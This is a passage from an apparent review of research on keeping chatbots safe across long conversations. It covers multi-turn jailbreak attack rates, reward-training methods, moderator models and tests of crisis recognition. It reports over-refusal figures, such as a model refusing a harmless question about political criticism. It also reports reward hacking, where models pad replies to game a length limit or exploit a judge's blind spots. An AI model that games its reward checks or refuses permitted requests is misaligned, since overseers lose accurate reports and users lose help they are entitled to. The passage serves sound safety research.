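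**Weights on the safe reply.** Ordinary imitation gives every word of a refusal equal weight, although some words matter more than others. To find them, TRACE compares the original model with a copy whose tendency to refuse has been disabled. For token j of the safe reply, the difference is

dⱼ = log P_original(token j) − log P_disabled(token j).

A large difference marks a token closely tied to refusal. TRACE then adds part of what comes later:

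Gⱼ = dⱼ + λGⱼ₊₁,

with λ set to 0.5. Suppose the reply is "I cannot help" and the three differences are 0.2, 2.0 and 0.4. The totals, worked out from the end, are 0.4 for "help", 2.2 for "cannot" and 1.3 for "I". By itself, "I" says little about refusal and would get the lowest weight. Because it leads into "cannot", it now ranks above "help". The method adjusts these totals for the length and style of the reply before turning them into training weights.

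**Pressure on the harmful reply.** Much of a harmful answer consists of harmless words, so training against the whole text wastes effort and may damage the model's ordinary language. TRACE instead chooses up to ten positions where the model being trained favours the harmful text most, relative to the original model. At each position, it trains against both the word in the example and the model's own most likely alternatives, because the model might otherwise learn to replace a harmful word with a synonym. The method isn't mathematically guaranteed to make every alternative less likely, and some of the alternatives may be safe.

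**A penalty on large changes.** TRACE uses no harmless examples to preserve the model's abilities. Instead, it adds a term to the loss,

L_total = L_safety + c‖∇L_safety‖,

where ∇L_safety is the gradient of the safety loss and c sets the strength of the penalty. The extra term favours solutions where the safety loss no longer pulls strongly on the weights, which should limit side effects. In practice, the method estimates this term by computing a second gradient at a nearby setting of the weights. Training Llama 3.1 8B took about three hours on one high-end chip, twice as long as direct preference optimisation.

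The paper tested five models on seven kinds of multi-turn attack, two that replayed fixed user messages and five that used adaptive testers. An attack counted as successful if any reply in the conversation was harmful. The table gives the average success rate across the seven kinds of attack and, for comparison, the result for the best of seven other methods that used the same training examples.

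| Model | Before training | Best other method | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 62.3% | 53.1% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9% | 58.9% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 56.4% | 49.9% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 59.9% | 42.8% | 29.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 47.1% | 54.7% | 34.4% |

TRACE had the lowest attack success rate for every combination of model and attack. Ordinary training on the 400 examples did little for Llama 3.1 8B and made Qwen 3.6 27B more vulnerable than before, so the choice of objective mattered a lot. Scores on two general ability tests fell by at most 1.23 points. The protection is far from complete, since one adaptive attack still succeeded against Qwen 3.5 9B 76.7% of the time.

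On Llama 3.1 8B, the weights on the safe reply lowered attack success the most. Removing them from TRACE raised its average attack success rate from 27.1% to 50.4%. Adding them to ordinary preference training cut the rate from 58.9% to 41.3%, with almost no extra training time. Looking ahead also helped, since setting λ to zero raised TRACE's rate to 43.6%. Removing the special treatment of harmful replies raised it to 34.9%. Removing the penalty lowered it to 20.9%, but general ability suffered more.

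The exact figures may be unreliable. The researchers explored the method's settings on Llama 3.1 8B with the same tests they used for the final results, which can inflate a method's scores. Results from the other four models are more reliable because they used similar settings. All seven multi-turn results for the untrained Qwen 3.5 27B match those for Llama 3.1 8B to two decimal places, so Qwen's 59.9% is probably a copying error. On the two largest models, the closest competing method ran without its token weights or its harmless examples. TRACE's lead is probably too large for these problems to explain, but an independent team should repeat the experiment.

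TRACE also increases over-refusal. Llama 3.1 8B refused 5.5% of harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts before training and 17.2% afterwards. With a weaker penalty, it refused 12.2%, and average attack success was 31.3%. The closest competitor had similar over-refusal, at 11.8%, but much higher attack success, at 59.3%. With TRACE's strongest penalty, the model refused 47.5% of the harmless prompts.

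One of the paper's examples shows how a safety test can hide refusals of harmless questions. A user asked about common criticisms of political leaders, then asked which ones people most often direct at the current president. The model refused, saying such criticism was illegal or harmful, and the automatic judge recorded this as a successful defence.

### Are conversations necessary?

TRACE shows that training a model on single requests alone can substantially protect it over several turns. But the paper includes no model trained on conversations for comparison, so it doesn't show that conversation data is unnecessary. Even X-Boundary, which Lu and colleagues had designed around such data, was trained only on the 400 single requests.

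Used that way, X-Boundary barely reduced the success rate of the attack by SafeMTData's designers against Llama 3.1 8B, from 58.2% to 57.3%. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, which included conversations in the training data, the rate fell from 58.5% to 16.5% on Llama 3 8B. The two experiments used different models, amounts of data and testers, so conversations may explain only part of the gap. But together with the Qwen experiment, in which the same attack still succeeded 63.0% of the time after training on single requests, they suggest that conversation data matters a good deal for some methods.

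The theory behind TRACE helps to explain when single requests might be enough. Let R be the expected number of unsafe replies in a conversation. Under certain assumptions,

R ≤ [1 − ρ(1 − e^(2ε − Δ))]B + L.

B is the initial risk, the sum of the probabilities that the original model would give to unsafe words in the situations the trained model meets. The coverage, ρ, is the share of this risk in situations that match a training request with the same harmful aim. Δ measures how strongly training suppressed the harmful answer to that request, ε allows for the difference between a single request and a conversation, and L is any new risk that training created elsewhere.

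Suppose training makes harmful answers ten times less likely, ε is 0.2 and L is zero. If the training requests cover 80% of the risk, the limit on R falls to about 32% of B. If they cover 20%, it falls only to about 83%. Stronger suppression can't make up for poor coverage. The formula can't predict how much safer a real model will become, because the experiments measured none of these quantities and B isn't the risk of the original model in its own conversations.

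Training on single requests could plausibly cover deliberate escalation, since the user eventually wants something he could have asked for directly. The man who wants to trick his former partner, for example, could have asked for help with that in his first message. But a case like Allan Brooks's contains no forbidden request for a training example to match. Conversation data could represent that kind of failure, but the datasets described here don't, because they also begin with harmful requests.

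Developers could combine conversation data with TRACE's objective. The objective doesn't require the text before the reply to be a single request, so the same weights could be applied to a reply that follows ten earlier turns. To find out what each contributes, researchers could train four copies of a model on equal amounts of data, one for each combination of single requests or conversations with ordinary preference training or TRACE. The tests would have to include unfamiliar kinds of escalation and long harmless conversations, with results for each turn. Every study above reports whether a short conversation failed, but none shows whether training makes the risk rise more slowly as a conversation continues.

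## Does reinforcement learning over many turns work better?

A model trained on stored conversations learns to continue histories that other models wrote. Reinforcement learning lets it practise in conversations that it partly writes itself. A simulated user sends a message, the model replies, and the conversation continues from there. If the model gives in a little in its second reply, it has to deal with the result in its third. The score can depend on the whole conversation instead of a single reply.

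This kind of practice covers the situations that the model's own replies lead to, which change as the model improves. But a conversation contains many replies, so developers need a way to decide which ones deserve credit or blame, a problem researchers call credit assignment.

### One bad reply among four

Suppose a judge scores the four replies in a conversation 1.0, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, where 1 is best. The average is 0.75, although the third reply failed badly. A conversation with four mediocre replies, each scored 0.7, has a lower average, so training on the average would favour the conversation with the failure. Training on the minimum would reverse that ranking, since 0.2 is lower than 0.7, but it would ignore the other three replies in each conversation.

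*SaFeR-Steer*, published in April 2026, combines the two. It trains models that read images as well as text, with the reward

R = λm + (1 − λ)r̄,

where m is the lowest score in the conversation, r̄ is the average, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the worst reply counts. In the example,

R = 0.2λ + 0.75(1 − λ) = 0.75 − 0.55λ.

With λ at 0.5, the conversation scores 0.475, below the 0.7 for a conversation with four mediocre replies. The mediocre conversation scores higher whenever λ is above about 0.09.

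The reward still doesn't show which reply was at fault. The model has five conversations from each starting point, and training compares each one's reward with the group's average. If a group held only the two conversations above, the average would be 0.5875. Training would make every reply in the flawed conversation less likely, including the perfect first one, and every reply in the mediocre conversation more likely. These errors tend to even out over many conversations, because good first replies also appear in conversations that go well, but they make learning slower and noisier.

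The minimum also weakens the incentive to recover. Once a reply has scored 0.2, later replies can't raise the minimum. If the fourth reply scores 0.9 instead of 0.3, the average rises by 0.15, but with λ at 0.5 the reward rises by only 0.075. Training with a high λ therefore encourages a model to avoid mistakes more than to correct them.

### An adaptive tutor

SaFeR-Steer starts from single questions about images. A language model expands each one into the user messages for a conversation of up to ten turns. In some conversations the user's requests are harmless, in some the user hides a harmful aim, and in some the user tries hard to get the model to break its rules.

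The student model begins by imitating good example conversations. In these, one language model adapts the user's messages to the conversation, and another writes the replies. The researchers kept only the 12,934 conversations in which every reply was safe enough and the replies were helpful on average.

Reinforcement learning then uses 2,000 more conversations, which average about seven turns. Another language model, the tutor, scores each of the student's replies for safety, usefulness and faithfulness, then writes the next user message to exploit weaknesses in that reply. The table shows the results for two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. Each cell gives the percentage of test conversations that passed for safety, then the percentage that passed for helpfulness.

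| Model | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 12.55 / 27.13 | 41.61 / 57.57 | 55.58 / 70.27 |
| 7B | 24.66 / 46.48 | 50.31 / 66.86 | 64.89 / 72.35 |

Imitation produced about two-thirds of the safety gain, and reinforcement learning added another 14 to 15 points. Some of those points may come from the 2,000 extra conversations, since the researchers didn't test a model that used those conversations for more imitation.

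In further tests on the 3B model, the success of reinforcement learning depended heavily on the training before it. Without the imitation stage, the safety score reached only 24.48, far below imitation alone. When both stages used single questions instead of conversations, reinforcement learning lowered the multi-turn safety score from 21.77 to 17.14. With conversations but without the tutor's adaptive messages, the score was 51.09, still 9.5 points above imitation, so most of the benefit came from practice in conversations and didn't require a user who reacts. Removing the combined reward also lowered the score to 51.09.

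The pass mark for safety is strict. The judge scores each reply from −3 to 3, and a conversation passes if its average is at least 2.8. An ideal refusal earns 3, one that lectures the user earns 2, and a bare refusal earns 1 at most. A conversation with scores of 3, 3, 3 and 2 averages 2.75, so it fails even though none of its replies is harmful. The low scores before training may therefore partly reflect how the model refused.

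A different measure suggests that most of the gain is real. When only replies with a negative score count as failures, so that bare refusals don't, the share of conversations that got through ten turns without a failure rose from 9% to 80%. A high helpfulness score doesn't show that the model still answers harmless questions, because the judge is instructed not to mark a correct refusal as unhelpful.

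### Less drift or later drift?

The researchers report that after training, failures came in later turns or did not occur before the test ended. When they counted any reply scoring below 2 as a failure, the share of conversations that went ten turns without a failure rose from 4% to 71%.

The same change could occur in a model that doesn't drift at all, if training made every turn safer. If the chance of failure were the same at every turn, those survival rates would correspond to about 27.5% per turn before training and 3.4% afterwards. Half the conversations would have failed by turn 3 before training, and by turn 21 afterwards.

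Results by conversation length are more informative. The researchers also ran the 3B model on SafeMT, an independent test with conversations of different lengths. The table gives attack success rates.

| Length | Before training | After training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 turns | 25.55% | 6.15% | 76% |
| 4 turns | 41.85% | 16.65% | 60% |
| 6 turns | 38.40% | 17.65% | 54% |
| 8 turns | 33.50% | 20.75% | 38% |

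The trained model was safer at every length, but its advantage shrank after two turns. The success rate of attacks against it more than tripled between two turns and eight, while the untrained model's rate rose by less than a third. The trained model therefore drifts more in relative terms. The longer conversations may contain harder requests, but both models faced the same ones. Eight turns is also well within the range of conversation lengths used in training.

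The researchers' own test gives a more hopeful hint. Before training, the 3B model wrote at least one unsafe reply in 82.06% of conversations, and its last reply was unsafe in 55.65%. After training, these figures fell to 32.18% and 2.55%. If both measures define an unsafe reply in the same way, about 92% of the conversations with an unsafe reply now ended safely, up from 32%. The model may have learned to recover after an unsafe reply, or the last messages may have been easy to refuse after some training. This test came from the same process as the training data, so SafeMT is a better guide to unfamiliar conversations. On SafeMT, training greatly reduced the failure rate, but the rate still rose as conversations got longer.

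### Finding the turn that matters

TAD-Align, the method in *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (January 2026), tries to identify the turns that most need training. Like SaFeR-Steer, it trains models that read images as well as text. The model being trained writes eight replies at each turn, and a larger model scores them for safety and helpfulness. TAD-Align gives a turn more weight if some of the eight replies are safe and others aren't.

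Let r̄ₜ be the average safety score at turn t and Varₜ the variance, which measures how widely the eight scores differ. The method calculates

Uₜ = Varₜ × e^(−r̄ₜ)

and gives each turn the weight

αₜ = e^(Uₜ) / Σₖ e^(Uₖ).

The reward is the weighted sum of the safety scores plus a tenth of the helpfulness scores. Suppose safety runs from 0 to 1, and at one turn out of four, half the replies score 1 and half score 0. The variance at that turn is 0.25 and the average is 0.5, so U is about 0.15. If all eight replies get the same score at each of the other three turns, the turn with split scores gets 28% of the weight and the others get 24% each, so on this scale the method moves the weights only slightly from an equal 25%.

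A turn where all eight replies are equally unsafe has no variance, so it gets no extra weight. The paper claims that the exponential term handles this case, but multiplying that term by a variance of zero still gives zero. The model couldn't learn much from such a turn anyway, because this kind of reinforcement learning compares better replies with worse ones. This is one reason to teach a model to refuse before reinforcement learning begins, which TAD-Align does with about 500 examples. Without these examples, the model often answered harmful questions even when it had recognised the intention behind them.

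The researchers compared three ways of weighting the turns in eight-turn SafeMT conversations, using a 7B model whose attack success rate was 48.9% before training. The last two columns show how often a judge preferred the trained model to the original, so 50% means no difference.

| Weighting | Attack success | Preferred for helpfulness | Preferred for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| All turns equal | 29.5% | 27.4% | 53.5% |
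| More weight where replies differ | 28.1% | 63.2% | 58.2% |
| Lowest safety score | 10.4% | 52.0% | 52.6% |

The new weights mainly stopped the model from refusing too much and barely reduced attack success. Including the lowest score reduced attack success far more, which supports its use in SaFeR-Steer, but it also made the model somewhat less helpful.

TAD-Align also appears to take the earlier part of each conversation from a stored dataset. If so, the model is trained on many attempts at the next reply, but never in a conversation shaped by its own earlier replies.

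Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, assign credit more directly, by looking at what each reply leads to. Their method works on text alone. It takes two possible replies, r and r′, to the same conversation, continues the conversation from each one with a simulated attacker, and scores the two endings. Training then minimises

[ (1/η)(log ρ(r) − log ρ(r′)) − (R(end) − R(end′)) ]²,

where ρ is a reply's new probability divided by its old one, R is the score of the ending, and η controls how strongly the model responds.

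The man from the previous section asks whether his former partner can still see his old messages after blocking him. One reply only answers the question, while a second also says that blocking is a request to be left alone. Suppose the conversation that follows the first reply ends badly and scores 0.3, while the one that follows the second scores 0.8. With η at 1, training aims to raise the second reply's probability relative to the first's by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65, even though the first reply contained nothing harmful.

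This approach can rank the worse reply higher by chance. Suppose conversations end badly 30% of the time after the better reply and 50% of the time after the worse one. If the method samples one ending for each reply, it will rank the worse reply higher in 30% of the pairs whose endings differ. Sampling more continuations would reduce the error, but each requires generating a whole conversation.

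Guo and colleagues also train the attacker, so the two models improve alternately over three rounds. They report better safety without more over-refusal, but they trained old models (Llama 2 7B and Zephyr 7B) and used conversations of at most five turns. A later comparison on newer models was less favourable.

### When the judge becomes the target

That comparison comes from *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, October 2026), which objects to using judges as rewards. The paper points out that judges often disagree, so a model trained on one judge's verdicts also learns from that judge's mistakes. It can also learn to exploit those mistakes, which is known as reward hacking.

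A judge's mistakes are more dangerous in training than in testing. Suppose a judge misses 2% of harmful replies, and the ones it misses all open with a long safety warning. This changes a test score only slightly, but in training those replies get full reward, so the model writes more of them. If the model eventually puts the warning on every harmful reply, the judge will miss them all and rate the model as perfectly safe.

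Ma and colleagues therefore replaced the judge with a rule. Before each reply, their model writes a line about what the user wants and whether it could cause harm, then a line with its decision to comply or refuse. The training conversations are developed from requests known to be harmful or harmless, so the correct final decision is also known. The reward is 1 if the model's last decision matches the correct one and a reply follows, and 0 otherwise.

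The design builds on the finding by Qi and colleagues that the first few words of a reply largely determine the rest, so it puts an explicit decision first. When Ma and colleagues overwrote the decision with "refuse", even the untrained model replied safely. Overwriting it with "comply" made the untrained model far less safe, but the trained models stayed much safer, so training had changed more than the decision.

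Only the last turn earns a reward, which avoids having to divide credit among the turns. When the researchers spread the reward over all turns, the model became less safe and refused less. They suggest that the model learned to comply from the early turns, which are mostly harmless.

Models can game rules too. The model could have earned full marks by writing only "refuse", so the reward also requires a reply. When the length limit applied to the whole conversation, the model learned to pad its replies to the easy early messages until no room remained for the difficult later ones. The researchers fixed this by limiting each reply separately.

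They trained two models and compared their method with others on the same data. The table gives the average share of safe results across five multi-turn tests, followed by the over-refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.9% / 10.0% | 46.1% / 7.2% |
| Imitation | 75.9% / 14.0% | 59.9% / 17.6% |
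| Ordinary preference training | 69.4% / 10.4% | 80.2% / 26.0% |
| MTSA | 69.2% / 10.8% | 84.8% / 38.4% |
| X-Boundary | 86.3% / 16.8% | 64.6% / 18.8% |
| Instruction to decide first, no training | 66.3% / 8.0% | 71.8% / 14.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with the rule | 90.4% / 20.4% | 93.4% / 26.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with a judge | 92.9% / 21.6% | 87.6% / 16.8% |

Models trained with either version of reinforcement learning were much safer than those trained by imitation. The instruction to decide first accounts for part of this, especially on Qwen3, but training added at least 16 points in every case. MTSA did no better than ordinary preference training on Llama, and its small advantage on Qwen3 came with much more over-refusal. However, the MTSA tested here was a rival team's version, which used a fixed set of conversations instead of an attacker that improves alongside the model.

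Over-refusal is a bigger problem than the XSTest figures suggest. On a second set of harmless prompts, the rule-trained Llama refused 54.4%, up from 30.0% before training, and Qwen3 refused 56.8%, up from 15.6%. Few users would call the loss of helpfulness modest, as the paper does, if the model refused half their sensitive questions.

The results only partly support the objection to judges. The rule did better than the judge on Qwen3 but worse on Llama. Only the judge's version let the model redirect the user safely instead of refusing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

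The paper's figures show no sign that the models learned on a large scale to fool the classifier that served as their judge. If they had, their scores should have risen much more with that classifier than with an independent judge. Training raised Llama's average safety score by 29.6 points according to the classifier and 32.4 according to the independent judge, and Qwen3's by 13.5 and 16.5. This is a rough check, and the classifier's scores started higher, so they had less room to rise. Longer training might still lead to gaming, because the model would have more time to find the classifier's weaknesses.

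The tests are a more serious limitation. Ma and colleagues fixed the user's messages in advance for both training and testing, so the model sees its own earlier replies but the user never reacts to them. As in any fixed test, this can make it easier for the model to keep refusing. Two of the five tests also use the same kinds of attack as the training data. On conversations written by people trying to break the model's rules, the rule-trained Llama model was safe only 58.5% of the time and the rule-trained Qwen3 model 75.2%. The researchers acknowledge that they don't yet know how well their method resists adaptive attackers.

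### Conversations with nothing to refuse

All four methods mainly teach models to resist users with a harmful aim, in conversations of ten turns or fewer. The choice of reward would matter more in longer conversations, because one bad reply would barely lower a reward based on the average score. If 49 replies score 0.9 and one scores 0.2, the average is only 0.014 lower than if all 50 had scored 0.9, while the minimum is 0.7 lower.

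Neither the average score nor the minimum would help much in a case like Allan Brooks's. If a judge gave each of ChatGPT's reassurances 0.8, both would be 0.8, and the conversation would look acceptable throughout. A choice between complying and refusing doesn't fit his case either, because he needed an honest answer about his mathematics.

Scoring the end of the conversation, as MTSA does, seems better suited to this problem. A simulated user could start with a mistaken theory, and the reward could depend on whether they still believed it after fifty turns. An encouraging reply at the third turn would then earn less reward if it tended to lead to a delusion. But chance would strongly affect how any single conversation went over the next 47 turns, so the developer would need many long simulations to judge one early reply.

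## Can a model learn to notice risk that builds up over many messages?

A score for the end of a conversation does little to teach a model which earlier remark should have changed its reply. Suppose a woman is getting a chatbot's help with job applications. She mentions that she has hardly slept since losing her last job, and a few messages later that her sister would be better off without her to worry about. Eight turns after that, she asks for help writing instructions so that somebody else could take over looking after her cat. The request would be harmless from someone about to go on holiday, but after her earlier remarks it could mean that she is thinking of suicide.

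The chatbot may treat the request as ordinary and write a feeding schedule, which is a failure to recognise the risk. Or it may recognise the risk and still respond badly, for instance by refusing to discuss the cat, or by adding a helpline number to the schedule and carrying on as before. A better reply would be:

> I can help with the instructions, but first I want to ask about you. You said you've hardly slept and that your sister would be better off without you. Are you thinking about ending your life? If you are, I'd like you to call a crisis line or someone you trust now. I can help you find a number.

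The chance that a model replies well to a risk is roughly the chance that it recognises the risk multiplied by the chance that it then responds well. If a model recognises 90% of risks and responds well to half of those, it replies well 45% of the time. Perfect recognition would raise that only to 50%, whereas responding well to 90% of the risks it recognises would raise it to 81%. Developers therefore need to know which of the two limits a model more.

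### When recognition doesn't help

Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) separated the two experimentally in *Risk and Refusal*. They gave eight models social media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In some runs the prompt also contained labels identifying this content, in others a response protocol developed with clinicians, and in others both.

On posts from a Reddit forum about suicide, the labels made replies significantly riskier for four of the eight models and safer for none. With the labels, the share of posts that Llama 3.1 8B avoided engaging with fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, but the share of its replies with at least one risky feature rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. On another set of posts, Gemma 3 27B overlooked distress less often with the labels, but the share of its replies with inaccurate information, such as irrelevant support services, rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. The clinicians'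 protocol alone reduced risk in 22 of 24 comparisons. With both the protocol and the labels, 1.9% to 3.3% of replies to the Reddit posts had a risky feature.

The experiment used single posts and gave the protocol as an instruction in the prompt, so it doesn't show what training would do in a long conversation. But it suggests that developers should train models in how to respond as well as in what to look for.

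*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in 960 simulated conversations of 20 turns, held through the chatbots' public interfaces. The simulated users were in a suicidal crisis. Grok 4.3 recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations, yet 82.5% of them contained at least five instances of harmful behaviour. Claude Sonnet 5 recognised the risk less reliably when users had moved from suicidal thoughts to planning, but it had the lowest rate of repeated harm, at 10%.

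The judge, an OpenAI model, had to infer recognition from the replies, so the two measures aren't fully independent. Six experts reviewed the definitions it used, but that doesn't show how accurately it applied them.

A chatbot can also respond well and badly in the same reply. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), leading models explicitly encouraged suicide or reinforced delusions far less often than earlier versions did. But most still helped too readily with tasks such as farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent, and sometimes they advised the user to seek support in the same message.

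### OpenAI's update of October 2025

Two months after acknowledging that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, OpenAI described a new version of GPT-5 in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners had helped by writing ideal replies, rating the models' replies or advising on the approach. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to sensitive conversations, covering the replies it wanted and those it didn't. It used these guides to train the model and measure the results, but doesn't specify the training method.

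OpenAI claims in its announcement that unsatisfactory replies fell by 65–80%, based on the estimates of real use in the first column below. The second column shows how much less often clinicians found undesired replies from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. The third shows the share of replies that met OpenAI's standard in automated tests of the previous and new versions of GPT-5.

| Subject | Reduction in real use | Reduction found by clinicians | Automated test |
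|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The estimates for real use don't isolate the effect of training. OpenAI had also begun sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and it attributes the reduction for suicide and self-harm to additional safeguards as well as the new model. The automated tests compare the two versions more directly, on conversations chosen for their difficulty, but they measure compliance with the guides OpenAI used in training, so a high score partly shows that the model learned the guides. Clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

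Later results support the largest gain but not all the smaller ones. When OpenAI retested both versions for its report on GPT-5.1, the mental health score again rose sharply, from 0.251 to 0.944. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* had also reported a rise from 0.874 to 0.933 on a separate test of conversations about self-harm intent, but both versions scored 0.893 in the retest. The reasoning version of GPT-5.1 scored only 0.684 on mental health, so the October improvement had not fully carried over to every model in the family.

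OpenAI built a new test for long conversations from real-world scenarios that were especially likely to go wrong, and it estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable. It doesn't define reliability or give the number of turns. If 95% of replies were safe and failures were independent, only about 8% of 50-turn conversations would be free of failures. If 95% of those conversations were free of failures instead, about 0.1% of replies would be unsafe.

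OpenAI also states that the new model's safety "holds up better over long conversations" than before. This claim concerns drift, but it comes from a test in which users asked for instructions for self-harm or suicide. A model could pass by refusing an explicit request whenever it came, without connecting it to earlier signs of distress. The October announcement is therefore better evidence of safer replies than of an ability to notice risk that builds up gradually.

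### Earlier signals and safety notes

OpenAI's May 2026 update to ChatGPT dealt with gradual risk directly. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that OpenAI trained the model to use earlier warning signs when it interprets a later request. The work covered suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

OpenAI combined this with an approach it calls safe completion, in which the model refuses the unsafe part of a request and answers the rest cautiously. If the woman with the cat also asked for a farewell letter, the chatbot could decline to write it but still ask about her safety and offer to help her find someone to feed the cat this week.

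Training can't help the model use information it doesn't have. If the user made worrying remarks on Monday and asks about the cat in a new conversation on Thursday, the remarks aren't normally in the context. OpenAI therefore introduced safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier conversations. A note might record that the user reported severe sleeplessness and described herself as a burden to her sister. With such a note, n, the model draws its first reply from P(r₁ | s, n, u₁) instead of P(r₁ | s, u₁).

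A separate model, trained to reason about safety, writes the notes. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Mental health professionals advised on when to create a note and how long ChatGPT should consider it. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use the notes carefully.

In internal tests, OpenAI measured how often the model gave the intended safe response. The last column of the table is calculated from the reported gains, assuming they are relative. A rate can't exceed 100%, so a relative gain of 50% means the starting rate was at most two-thirds.

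| Test | Reported improvement | Highest possible starting rate |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation, suicide and self-harm | 50% | 67% |
| One long conversation, harm to others | 16% | 86% |
| Several conversations, suicide and self-harm | 39% | 72% |
| Several conversations, harm to others | 52% | 66% |

The results across several conversations are for GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI gives no starting rates for any of the tests. A gain of 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, with the model still failing in four cases out of ten, or from 60% to 90%, with it failing in one out of ten. Since the new rate can't exceed 100%, the old model must have failed at least a third of the time in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI also doesn't break the results down by conversation length, so they don't show whether the risk now rises more slowly from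 turn to turn.

The gains within one conversation probably come from training and the updated policies behind it, because the earlier messages were already in the context and OpenAI presents the notes as a solution for separate conversations. Across conversations, the notes supply the missing information and training teaches the model how to use it, so the gains of 39% and 52% come from both. OpenAI doesn't report how the newly trained model did without notes, or how the old model did with them. Goel and colleagues' experiment with labels suggests that notes alone might have achieved little, but their labels identified the content of a post already in the prompt rather than adding facts from an earlier conversation.

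OpenAI also evaluated the notes themselves more than 4,000 times. The notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An average of 4.34 could mean that most notes had small flaws, or that about one in six was badly wrong, with a score of 1, and the rest scored 5. A false note that a user had threatened a colleague could make that user's next ordinary question look suspicious.

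In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes. This suggests that the notes didn't noticeably lower general quality, but it doesn't show how often the notes or the new training made ChatGPT wrongly treat a conversation as risky.

### A second model that reads along

A developer can also leave the chatbot unchanged and use a second model to recognize risk. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, STREAM, for dealing with deliberate escalation. Before each reply, a small moderator model reads the whole conversation, reasons about possible risks and decides whether to issue a warning. The software attaches any warning to the user's message, and the chatbot decides how to respond.

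The training data consists of 2,177 conversations generated with known attack methods. Human annotators marked whether each turn showed harmful intent, noted which of 37 categories applied, and rated its severity from 0 to 10. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote reasoning to accompany these labels. Kuo and colleagues trained a very small model (1.5 billion parameters) to imitate the reasoning and warnings.

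With GPT-4.1 as the chatbot, the trained moderator reduced the average success rate of three multi-turn attacks from 83.3% to 40.7%. The same small moderator without the special training reduced it only to 79.3%, so most of the reduction came from the training. With the trained moderator, success rates fell from 88% to 18% for one attack and from 62% to 14% for another, which was also a source of training data, but only from 100% to 90% for the third. An attack counted as successful only if the reply received the worst possible harm score, so these figures leave out less severe failures.

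STREAM helped other chatbots less. The average fell from 84.7% to 58.0% with OpenAI's o4-mini, and from 80.7% to 57.3% with a small open model. The moderator may have missed more of the risk in those conversations, or the chatbots may have responded to fewer of its warnings. Kuo and colleagues don't report how often each happened, so it is hard to know whether to improve the moderator or the chatbot.

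The paper also doesn't test for false alarms in long harmless conversations. All the training conversations came from attacks, and the annotators knew the attacker's goal from the start, so they could see harmful intent in early messages that would otherwise look innocent. The moderator is also instructed to warn when in doubt. The available evidence on side effects comes from ordinary test questions. With STREAM, GPT-4.1's score on a general knowledge test fell from 91.3% to 87.2%, or about 47 more wrong answers among 1,140 questions. Unnecessary warnings could explain this drop, but the paper doesn't show that they do.

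False alarms matter because serious risk is rare. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a moderator recognised 90% of these people and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would correctly flag 1,350 and wrongly flag about 9,985, so only about one alarm in eight would be justified. Most people will lose little if the chatbot responds to an alarm with a kind question, but if it refuses to continue, a cautious moderator could make it useless to thousands who were never at risk.

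The design could also be adapted to unprompted drift. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tested nine chatbots with simulated vulnerable users and found that risk typically accumulated over several turns. It suggests a classifier that checks each turn for early escalation and triggers changes to the chatbot's message before the user sees it. Such a system would need to supply a better reply as well as a warning.

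### What independent tests found in 2026

*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, by Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), has the clearest independent test of whether models notice gradual risk. They worked with three mental health support workers to write nine versions of a 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks. The user mentions five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, either all in the last message or one at a time at turns 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. Two of the support workers set the minimum acceptable response for each version. These minimums ranged from gently suggesting support to putting the user's safety before the task.

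| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out | At least suggested support, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |

All the conversations were equally long, so length can't explain the gap between the first two columns. The support workers also expected almost the same response however the signs appeared. Peart and colleagues had edited the signs slightly to make them read naturally in one message, but every model still showed the gap when the wording was identical.

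GPT-5.5 usually reacted to the user's distress even when the signs were spread over several messages, but far too weakly. It may have failed to connect the signs, or connected them and still put the task first. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the last message always contained one sign and there was no version with that sign alone. The experiment also scored only the reply at turn 21, so a model got no credit for urging the user to see a doctor at turn 11.

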